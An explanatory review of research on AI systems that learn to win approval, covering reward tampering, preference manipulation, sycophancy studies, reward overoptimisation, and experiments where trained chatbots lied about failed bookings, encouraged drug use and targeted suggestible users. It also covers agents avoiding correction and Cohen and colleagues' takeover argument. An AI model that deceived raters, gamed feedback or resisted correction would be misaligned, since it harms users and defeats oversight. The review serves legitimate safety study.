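In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) use these diagrams to look for *instrumental goals*, things a system has reason to bring about because they increase its reward. Influencing something can be an instrumental goal only if it lies on a chain of arrows from one of the system's actions to its reward. In the town example, when a poll taken after the campaign sets the goal, a chain runs from the campaign to residents' opinion, to the goal, to the score. Setting the goal from residents' opinion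 before the campaign breaks this chain, because the campaign cannot change that earlier opinion.

An instrumental goal is impossible without a chain, but the presence of a chain shows only that such a goal is possible. An arrow means that one thing may affect another, and the actual effect could be zero or too small to be worth pursuing.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish between tampering with the reward function, which is the rule that turns information into a score, and tampering with the information the function receives. In one of their grid examples, the agent should collect diamonds, but tiles on the floor control how much reward it gets for diamonds and for rocks. A standard reward-maximising agent does best by using the tiles to make both rewarding and then collecting everything. In another example, the agent can corrupt its information by attaching pictures of diamonds to its own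 camera and carrying them into the goal area.

A system trained on human feedback can change its reward function by persuading the raters whose judgments train the reward model, or corrupt the function's input by giving an already trained reward model false evidence. Everitt and colleagues thought serious tampering was mostly beyond the abilities of systems at the time, but researchers have since trained language models that learn to manipulate their raters.

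Fixing the objective in advance can create the opposite incentive. A system that judges its plans by its present objective, and anticipates that a new objective would change its later behaviour, has reason to protect the present one, even from corrections. In the grid, the agent's initial reward function mistakenly rewards collecting rocks, and a visit to the user would correct the error. Such an agent avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues describe designs that remove both incentives under stated assumptions, one of which is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if, for example, other people can see the objective and respond to it.

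The diagrams also cannot show which influence on raters is acceptable. Someone has to decide that, because Everitt and colleagues define tampering as influence that breaks the conditions under which the designers expected the reward to match the intended task. A chatbot that explains a mistake clearly and one that flatters the user may both raise their ratings by changing the user's mind.

### Incentives that a change of method can reveal

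A system can respond to these incentives without planning to. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies programs that change the data they later receive. For example, a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve its score by learning more about its users or by driving away those whose clicks are hard to predict.

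Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if a behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* if the learning method would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the system actually behaves that way. An incentive can be present but hidden. For instance, a recommender trained only on the current click may never learn that the articles it shows today affect its audience tomorrow.

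One of Krueger and colleagues' tests adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, or defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. In the test, an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, while cooperating adds one point to the next round. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 a round, and one that always cooperates averages 0. The agents were trained to consider only the current round, so they were meant to defect. With ordinary training, they usually did.

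The outcome often changed with the addition of *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Agents that happened to cooperate had rounds with higher rewards, so the selection step copied them without any agent having to look ahead. Agents trained with one standard learning method also cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs without population-based training, so selection wasn't the only cause.

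Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender in which showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate and also changed the audience faster. The audience typically collapsed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Because the researchers built the possibility of drift into the simulation, the experiment shows that a training method can speed up drift, but not how much any real platform changes its users. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%, which suggests that weak systems may look safe because they cannot yet exploit the incentive.

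Product development can include a similar selection step. An *A/B test* randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares their behaviour. A company that repeatedly keeps the version with more returning users selects for whatever brings them back, including changes in the users themselves, even if it trained each version only on single replies. Krueger and colleagues did not study A/B tests, but their result is a reason to examine the whole development process, not only the training objective.

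Users can also try to steer the system. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models people who decide deliberately whether to open something but then stay longer than they would like. Suppose a tempting video holds a user for ten minutes and a more valuable one for five. If the user always opens the valuable video, an algorithm that maximises viewing time will favour that video only if the user opens the tempting one less than half the time. Refusing the tempting video means giving up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. Shirali proves that users who look far enough ahead can steer the algorithm, while more short-sighted users end up serving its objective. Even a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, considerably reduces the foresight needed.

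### When people's preferences change

In Shirali's model, users' interests are fixed within each session. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person's state of mind θ determines how they score what the system does, and the system's actions can change θ. The same person can therefore give the same event different scores, depending on when they judge it.

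In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the idea at first and scores the first exposure −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further exposure +100. The running total is 0 after two exposures and 100 after three. If the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, the best policy over three or more steps is to convert him.

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders that maximise clicks over time come close to this objective, because each click reflects the user's state of mind at that moment. They liken standard RLHF to a different objective, which scores everything that came before by the person's final opinion. Raters choose between answers after reading them, so an answer can win partly by changing the rater's standards.

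Planning further ahead can make influence more worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simplified case with two states of mind and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the long-run average reward after influence is higher than the best average without it, influence becomes optimal once the system plans far enough ahead. For example, if influence loses 100 points of reward at first and then gains one point per step, the system recovers the loss after 100 steps. Short planning horizons are also risky. Clickbait brings clicks immediately, while the loss of trust comes later, so a system that considers only the next click has more reason to use it.

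Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgment should count.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores the person's earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
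| Natural-shift reward | The person they would have become without the system | Gives up on improving that path, and can still favour influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if their preferences develop as they would have without the system | Often leaves inaction as the best option |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring all later effects | Permits clickbait and limits what the system can do |
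| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that designers consider correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

Using the person's initial judgment resembles the earlier-opinion rule that stopped the town's system from campaigning. It removes the reward for making people easier to please, but not every reason to influence them. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, who wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he then scores each step at −10. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the highest-scoring policy is to keep him one, and asking him again later may not correct this.

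ParetoUD is meant to allow only influence that is clearly good. A policy passes if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every set of preferences that the person could reach. But Bob, with his original preferences, objects to any exposure, so only inaction passes. Carroll and colleagues find that each of the eight objectives either permits influence that people would have good reason to reject or forbids nearly everything the system could do.

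The numbers alone don't determine which side of the dilemma is worse. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe a case where influence seems desirable. Bob's scores could equally describe a patient who dreads physiotherapy and later values it. A ban on influence would also rule out much of what teachers and therapists do. Carroll and colleagues find some comfort in the fact that people manage to help one another acceptably without a general theory of whose preferences count.

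### What people would want if they knew more

Carroll and colleagues list a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, among the objectives in the privileged category. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky argues that an extremely powerful AI should not simply do what people currently ask for. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, in one sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky calls the request Fred's decision and the underlying wish his *volition*.

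For humanity as a whole, he proposes acting on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and had become more like the people we wish to be. The system would predict how people's views would develop under those conditions, act where the predicted views agree, and leave options open where they diverge. A strong, settled preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60%, so this would not be a majority vote.

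In the town, this would remove the benefit of some kinds of persuasion. If the campaign won residents over to A with a false claim about B's cost, better-informed residents would still favour B, and the lie would gain nothing. A poll would count the deceived majority at face value. But several inputs remain open to manipulation:

- *The starting record of each person.* Yudkowsky suggests a readout or model of the person's mind. If the system has already changed what people value, as well as what they believe, the prediction may start from the altered values.
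- *The facts.* The system supplies much of the information that the better-informed people would have, so errors or omissions in its knowledge would carry over.
- *The method of prediction.* Many different procedures could claim to show what someone would want on reflection. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the programmers choose the starting point, even if the process later revises its own method.

Taking the record before the system acts would protect the first input, and a fixed rule that linked such facts to an objective would be uninfluenceable in Armstrong and colleagues' sense. Taking the record early would not help if previous feeds or advertisers had already shaped people's values. Present opinion is also easier to check than a predicted wish, because people can repeat a poll but can't interview a better-informed version of themselves. Yudkowsky recognises a version of this danger among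 humans, and says a friend shouldn't act on a guess about someone's deeper wishes beyond the point where that person would readily agree.

The proposal is a statement of aims, and Yudkowsky warned that the technical problems might be impossible to solve. The same essay gives an early example of reward tampering, in which an AI whose goal is to have a reward button pressed might fill the solar system with ever-larger records of its reward.

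### Whether advanced systems would take control of their reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) make the fullest argument for that outcome in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They consider an idealised agent that must work out its goal from the rewards it receives. Suppose a chatbot gets a reward whenever a log records a thumbs-up. The reward could depend on satisfying the user or on the log entry, and in ordinary use both hypotheses predict the same rewards. If the chatbot writes a false entry and still gets the reward, only the hypothesis about the log fits the evidence. That hypothesis will also fit every later observation, because the reward always matches what the log records.

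The conclusion that such an agent would seize control of the signal depends on six assumptions, and some are much more secure than others.

1. The agent is at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses about how its world works. It therefore considers the log as well as the user. For a highly capable planner this seems reasonable.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of finding out more, and acts rationally on the result. A system that mostly repeats trained habits might never run the test.
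3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis about the user. This is easier to dispute, because training on human writing could give a model such a bias.
4. The test is cheap by either hypothesis. One false log entry costs almost nothing, though it could cost a great deal if the developers noticed and shut the system down.
5. Some way of controlling the reward exists, given a wide enough range of actions. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* notes that this fails for a simple system with restricted actions, but that internet access could open up many complex ones.
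6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat less capable opponents in any contest that it is possible to win. People trying to keep control of the reward would be such opponents.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that an agent that had secured control of its reward signal would keep using resources to make that control slightly safer. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the agent outcompeting people for energy and leaving them none to grow food. In an article for The Decoder, a technology news site, Cohen and colleagues write that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with human survival. Their argument concerns an agent that plans to maximise future reward, but it does not show that ordinary training produces one.

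Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, challenged that step in 2022. He argued that reward is not the optimisation target, as *Two notions of a goal* puts it. In the common training methods he had in mind, training uses reward as a number to adjust the model, strengthening whatever processes led to the rewarded action. If a chatbot gets a thumbs-up after looking up a fact, training may strengthen the habit of looking things up. It would strengthen a desire for thumbs-ups only if something like that desire were already helping to produce the answer.

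On this view, even a system that understands the reward signal may not want it. A person can refuse a drug they know would be intensely pleasurable because addiction would displace the things they care about. A system that had come to care about accurate answers could choose not to tamper with the log for a similar reason. Selecting a system for reward also doesn't guarantee that it will value reward. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but most people don't treat that as their main goal.

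The objection is strong against the claim that reward-seeking follows from the definition of reinforcement learning, but weaker as a prediction about language models. Before reinforcement learning begins, these models have been trained on text about rewards, ratings and AI systems that pursue them. Reasoning about reward could therefore help produce an answer, and reinforcement learning could then strengthen that reasoning. The objection does not apply to systems programmed to search for plans with the highest expected reward.

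### Three claims about approval

These arguments are easy to confuse because "the system optimises for approval" can mean three different things. The first is that training selects behaviour that wins approval. Krueger and colleagues support this claim by showing that their selection step spread cooperation among agents trained to ignore the future. Carroll and colleagues also support it, to the extent that real training approaches the optimal policies they analyse. This claim is enough to explain why the chatbot that Meta trained on heart reactions said goodbye too often. Turner's objection does not apply to it, because a habit can win approval even if the system does not represent approval.

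It can also mean that the system seeks approval as a goal and would choose it over doing the task well. Cohen and colleagues' argument depends on this claim, which Turner disputes. Everitt and colleagues support only a conditional version. If a system maximises observed reward, the diagrams show where it might have reason to tamper.

Finally, it can mean that the system is designed to update its goal from feedback. The town's system works this way, and Armstrong and colleagues analyse such designs directly. If the system takes the rule that sets its goal into account when it plans, that rule gives it an incentive to influence opinion, even if it doesn't value approval for its own sake. Yudkowsky's proposal also belongs here because it derives the goal from facts about people.

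Whether a deployed chatbot fits this third description depends on whether the system is taken to include its retraining. *Two notions of a goal* points out that a system with a training cut-off only acts after release, while a continual learner acts and learns at the same time. A chatbot with fixed weights does not revise its goal during a conversation. But if its developer trains the next version on users' reactions, the chatbot and its retraining together form a system that learns from feedback the current version helped to shape.

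An experiment in which a model learns to flatter its raters supports the claim about selection, but it cannot by itself show that approval is the model's goal. To test that, researchers would need to have the model choose between approval and success at the task, in situations where it can't get both and its training had not already rewarded either choice.

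## Experiments on people whose ratings and votes become the signal

Researchers have tested whether a like or vote reflects only a person's opinion of the item. They randomly assign people to groups that see the same item but differ in something that shouldn't affect that opinion, such as the number of earlier votes on display. If the groups then vote differently, the display caused the difference. The main experiments of this kind date from 2006 to 2013 and involve no AI. Newer ones vary what a chatbot says and test whether people give higher ratings to the replies that serve them better.

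### The same songs in eight separate markets

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes an experiment in which 14,341 people visited an online market of 48 songs by bands they didn't know. Most came from a website for teenagers. Visitors chose songs to play, rated each one from one to five stars while listening, and could then download it. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs, while others also saw how many earlier visitors had downloaded each song.

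The researchers divided the visitors who saw download counts among eight "worlds". Every song started with zero downloads in each world, and visitors saw only the counts from their own world. The researchers could therefore compare how the same song did with eight different sets of early listeners, which is impossible in an ordinary market because it has only one history. In a ninth market, people chose independently.

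Visible download counts made success more unequal. Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs have the same share of downloads and approaches 1 when one song has nearly all of them. The coefficient was higher in all eight worlds than in the independent group. Success also became harder to predict. A song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group.

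The researchers ran the experiment twice. In the first version, the songs appeared in a grid, in a different random order for each visitor. In the second, visitors who saw download counts got a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, and both inequality and unpredictability increased further. The second version changed the position of songs as well as the prominence of the counts, so some of the increase may have come from people starting at the top of the list. The combined effect is still relevant because many real websites also sort by popularity.

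Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent market. This measures the song's appeal to the visitors, many of them presumably teenagers, not what a music critic would think of it. Songs that were better by this measure did better on average. The best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

Someone who saw only one of the eight worlds would find clear favourites and might conclude that listeners largely agreed, even though the favourites would have been different in another world. A developer who collects votes from a single website likewise sees only one history, and collecting more votes from that site does not show what would have happened with different early voters.

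### False rankings that became real

The early leads in those markets arose by chance, but Salganik and Watts (2008) deliberately created false ones in *Leading the Herd Astray*. They inverted the true popularity ranking of songs in a similar market, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. The study had 12,207 participants.

For most songs, the false ranking became self-fulfilling, as invented popularity led to real downloads. But the very best songs, which started near the bottom of the false ranking, recovered their popularity in the long run, so the market as a whole did not settle into the inverted order. The deception still made popularity a poorer guide to appeal and led people to download fewer songs overall.

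*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, an article in the American Journal of Sociology, describes how a better option can regain the lead. Many people choose whatever is most popular, but a substantial number choose what they think is best. Their choices raise the better option's count, which gives later visitors a reason to choose it too.

A simplified calculation shows when people's own tastes can overcome a false lead. Suppose 70% of people would choose song A over song B if they saw no counts, but B has a false lead. If a fraction *s* of visitors always choose the leader and the rest follow their own taste, A receives 0.7 × (1 − *s*) of new downloads. A can overtake B only if this share is more than half, which requires *s* to be below about 29%. If 90% of people would choose A, the limit rises to about 44%. Outstanding songs can therefore recover under conditions that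 keep moderately better songs down, which fits what Salganik and Watts found.

If followers chose songs in proportion to their current share of downloads, instead of always picking the leader, even a few independent listeners would eventually bring A's share back to 70%. This could take a very long time, and a developer who collected the data early would still record B as the favourite.

### One extra vote on a news site

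A much smaller intervention can also have a lasting effect. In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor experimented on a working news site where readers voted comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly gave each of 101,281 new comments a false up-vote, a false down-vote or no extra vote. Aral explains in MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment* that they had to randomise because ordinary records make it hard to tell whether a high score reflects a comment's quality or the influence of early votes on later ones.

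The false up-vote made the next reader 32% more likely to vote the comment up. This increase is relative, so if 5 in 100 readers would have up-voted the comment anyway, between 6 and 7 would after the false vote. The effect accumulated as more readers arrived, and final scores were 25% higher on average.

Readers tended to correct false down-votes but add to undeserved praise. Where this happens, a site's scores will tend to be too high, even if its readers are honest.

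The up-vote effect also depended on the comment's topic and on whether readers were viewing the opinions of friends or enemies. Muchnik and colleagues attribute the herding to a combination of changed opinions and higher turnout on a site where people already tended to vote up. The score therefore partly measures how many people chose to vote. If ten more people vote and eight of them vote up, it rises by six even if nobody has changed their mind.

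### When crowds judge well

Following other people can be sensible. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* gives the example of a visitor to an unfamiliar city who chooses a busy restaurant because the other diners may know more about it. But a diner who chose the restaurant only because it was busy makes it look busier without adding information about the food.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. Suppose *n* people estimate a quantity. Each person's error has a typical size (standard deviation) σ and is zero on average, and the errors of any two people have correlation ρ. The typical error of their average is

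$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)\rho}$$

If individual errors have a standard deviation (σ) of 10 and are independent, the average of 100 people's estimates has a typical error of 1. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2, the typical error is about 4.6. Increasing the number of people to 10,000 reduces it only to about 4.5, because most of the remaining error is shared. A score based on thousands of votes can therefore be much less reliable than the number of votes suggests.

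In the music experiment, random halves of the independent group agreed with each other more closely than the worlds did. This is some evidence for the value of independence, because it means independent choices were more repeatable. An experiment on musical taste cannot show whether they were also more accurate.

Crowds probably don't need fully independent judgments to be wise, although James Surowiecki's book *The Wisdom of Crowds* treats independence as essential. The blog post *The difference between a herd and a crowd* summarizes his condition as each person's judgment being uncorrelated with the others'. In the simulated stock market of *Herding or wisdom of the crowd?*, moderate influence between investors made the market more efficient, and efficiency fell sharply only when influence reached 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Simulated investors follow rules the researchers set, so the result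 shows that some influence can help in principle, but not how much is too much for real people.

Independence also fails to help if people share a bias. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the arithmetic in the 18th century. If 101 people vote independently and each has a 60% chance of choosing the better of two answers, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further.

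People who rate chatbots generally don't see how others voted, which protects their ratings from the herding found in the music market and on the news site. Their ratings can still be skewed if they share a preference that favours worse answers.

### Ratings of chatbots that take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, looked for such a preference in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute adapted from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose cases in which the community had said they were. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past over eight turns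 with either an agreeing or a disapproving version of a chatbot.

Participants rated how right they felt and how willing they were to make amends, each from 1 to 7. The table gives the estimated effect of agreement in points on these scales.

| Measure | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
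| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants in the live chat felt 25% more in the right after talking to the agreeing chatbot, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Across the experiments, people rated the agreeing replies about 9–15% higher in quality. Cheng and colleagues also looked at letters participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. After a disapproving reply, 75% of the letters apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after an agreeing one.

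The difference in quality ratings is modest. The published margin of error for the live chat implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen user of the agreeing chatbot would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen user of the disapproving one about 59% of the time. In the earlier worked example, strong optimisation turned a similar preference, 62%, into 99% of outputs.

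The comparison is rough, because no participant chose between two replies and most people never press a rating button. The researchers assigned the replies at random, so they can show that agreement caused the higher ratings. But they did not train a chatbot on those ratings, and a real system might learn to win approval in some other way or have a second reward that limits agreement. The participants also had only one conversation, and someone whose relationship got worse after following the advice might rate the chatbot differently a month later.

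It is easiest to judge whether the disapproving replies served people better in the imagined disputes, where the Reddit community had judged the behaviour wrong. But that verdict is also a public vote, open to some of the same influences as votes on a news site. The real conflicts had no outside verdict. Some participants may have been in the right, in which case feeling surer of it and not apologising could be reasonable. Cheng and colleagues' case for harm in the live chat therefore depends on the view that people in a quarrel generally benefit from considering their own part in it. Their finding that agreeing replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often partly supports this view.

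The experiments also compared agreement only with disapproval, because the researchers found that people often read neutral replies as approval. Participants may therefore have been rewarding the chatbot for agreeing, punishing it for criticising them, or both.

*Does AI encourage lax thinking* (Hall and Hart, 2026) had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model with its default behaviour. Lee (2026) describes the results in a Korean blog post, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees"). People found the validating chatbot more appealing, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and developed their thoughts in more depth.

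The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one on appeal, enjoyment and depth of thought. For these users, ordinary chatbot behaviour was already close to the agreeable end, and the challenging version stood out. Lee gives the direction of the differences but not their size, so they cannot be compared with Cheng and colleagues' figures. A user's feeling of having learned something is also a kind of rating, and Lee points out that the study measured signs of engagement and did not test whether anyone made a better decision.

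Cheng and colleagues tested the default behaviour of 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of cases. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 family, which are now old, so the figure may not hold for current chatbots. It also doesn't show why the models agreed so often. Training on people's ratings could produce this behaviour, but so could the text the models learned from or the instructions companies gave them.

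A conversational style, like agreement, can win undeserved trust. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was wrong, according to McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. But in Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, a warm, human-like style had no significant effect of its own on how people rated the replies. Liao and Sundar tested factual information, while Cheng and colleagues tested personal advice, so style may matter more when people are judging facts.

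In their second experiment on imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although the text was the same. People gave lower ratings for quality and trust when they thought the source was an AI. But a reply that agreed with them changed their view of the dispute by about as much whether they thought it came from a person or an AI.

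Asking users to rate fairness instead of satisfaction might not solve the problem either. Participants often described the chatbot that agreed with them as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and in the live chat they rated it higher for both integrity and competence. The letters were more informative than the ratings in these experiments because they showed what people were prepared to say to the person they had fallen out with.

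## Experiments that train models to win approval

Unlike Cheng and colleagues, some researchers have trained models to earn higher ratings. Training can use many thousands of ratings, and the researchers expected some dangerous behaviour, so most used AI models instead of human raters.

### Where more optimisation stops helping

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study from the GPT-3 era, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised language models against the proxies while tracking the gold score. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing.

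They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence. Two formulas fitted the gold reward, one for best-of-N sampling and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constant *a* determines the early gain, and *b* determines how quickly it turns into a loss. Under best-of-N sampling, the gold reward peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. If *a* were 1 and *b* were 0.2, the gold reward under best-of-N sampling would peak at *d* = 2.5, equivalent to picking the best of about 1,400 answers.

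Gao and colleagues devised the best-of-N formula from samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for samples of up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more labels improved gold scores. The researchers attribute the eventual fall in gold scores mainly to Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal mechanism, as the policy starts producing text unlike the proxy's training data.

The penalty for drift did not help much. It made training settle earlier, but at any given distance from the starting model the gold reward was no higher than without the penalty, so developers could have got the same effect by stopping sooner. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

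GPT-3 is long out of date, but later work has extended the curve to newer methods, including some that adjust the policy directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality.

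The original curve left out how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit for an idealised case in which the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ:

$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here *K* is the permitted KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the limit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

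More data raises the limit very slowly. If *p* is 1, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.8 standard deviations, and 300,000 comparisons allow at most 5.2. Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on data with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The square root of log *M* fitted the best gold reward closely, although log *M* fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. They have not yet tested it with human preferences or full policy training.

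In all these experiments the gold standard is right by definition, so the loss comes from the gap between a rater and an imperfect copy of that rater. Gao and colleagues acknowledge, but did not measure, a second gap between the labels people give and what they really want. If a model can mislead the raters themselves, their approval may keep rising, with no peak to show the developer that something is wrong.

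Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared people's verdicts on a model's answers with the known correct answers, before and after RLHF. The training made answers more convincing without making them more correct. On a programming task, the trained models wrote partly wrong programs that still passed every test the evaluators had designed. The programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for.

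The researchers used ordinary training methods and did not set out to produce deception. Their models are now old, so the result does not show how often current chatbots mislead people. It is still useful because the raters were human.

### Four kinds of conversation

The people in that study judged answers for the researchers. An ordinary user's rating can also depend on how the reply makes them feel, and the chatbot may know a lot about the user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated such users and trained models on their ratings.

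Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote roughly 130,000 opening situations. The model in training, usually Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, replied to them, and another model, playing the user, rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers labelled the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, discarded the rest, and trained the model on these labels. They repeated the process with new conversations from the updated model until ratings levelled off.

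The training method, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, needs only single replies marked good or bad, so it suits data from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A different method that trained only on the best conversations gave similar results, but more slowly and less reliably.

The table gives the simulated users' average ratings when every user was gameable, meaning that behaviour that did not serve them could win their approval.

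| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user is tempted by something harmful, such as gambling or violence | Encourage it | 4.30 | 8.61 |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, and the user cannot see the error | Claim success or talk the user out of booking | 2.91 | 8.28 |
| Advice on actions | The user is unsure whether to do something risky | Leave out the risks | 8.35 | 9.50 |
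| Political questions | The user hints at an opinion and asks for the model's view | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion | 6.76 | 9.62 |

The starting model had already been through safety training and behaved almost entirely well, apart from some of its advice on actions. As its ratings rose, harmful conversations increased sharply in all four settings within a few rounds of training. In one therapy conversation, a chef who had promised his wife he would stay off heroin after an overdose was considering a small dose before a critic's visit. The trained model called it "a great idea". In another setting, it told a transplant patient that missing one dose of an anti-rejection drug probably wouldn't matter much.

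The booking setting does not depend on an unusual user, since nearly anyone would be pleased to hear that their table is reserved. The simulated user also had no way to check. The tool's error message included an instruction not to give false information, but the trained model gave it anyway. Sometimes the model ignored the error and kept asking for details.

In the advice setting, a second model estimated whether the user would go ahead after reading the advice. Users who did so reported enjoying themselves and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model could get higher ratings by persuading them. This resembles the theoretical cases in which a system benefits from changing its rater, but Williams and colleagues prefer the term *feedback gaming* to *tampering* because they did not think their models changed users' preferences in a deep or lasting way.

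Some habits carried over to settings a model had not trained on. The model trained on advice also lied about bookings, and its average rating there was 7.68, compared with 2.91 for the original model. The model trained on therapy talk scored 9.56 on political questions, nearly as high as the model trained on them.

### When only 2% of users are gameable

Few real people would give a thumbs-up for encouragement to steal, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population in which as few as 2% of users were gameable. The model received a short background note on each user, similar to what a commercial chatbot's memory feature provides. The notes described gameable users as easily led or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

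The trained model behaved harmfully with the suggestible 2% of users and appropriately with nearly everyone else. In one example, two versions of a restaurant owner called Mateo asked for help with his temper in identical words. The model offered to help the independent Mateo find the causes of his anger, but advised the suggestible one to shout at his staff and family more often.

The ratings show why training led to this split. Gameable users rated the model trained only on them 8.61, but other users rated it 1.42, compared with 6.79 for the original model. Treating all users as that model does would raise the overall average only if more than about 55% of them were gameable. When only 2% are, harmful replies can raise the average only if the model confines them to gameable users.

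After training on the mixed population, the model's average rating rose from 4.30 to 6.50 among gameable users and from 6.79 to 7.14 among the others. A developer who looked only at the overall average would see it rise from about 6.74 to 7.13, with nearly nine-tenths of that increase coming from the 98% of users with whom the model behaved well.

In a post that shares the paper's title, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers argue that the number of users whose feedback can be gamed probably matters more than their share of all users. A language model can learn about Paris even if very little of its training text is about Paris. By the same reasoning, a service with hundreds of millions of users could supply enough examples even if such users were extremely rare, as long as something in the conversation distinguished them from other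 users.

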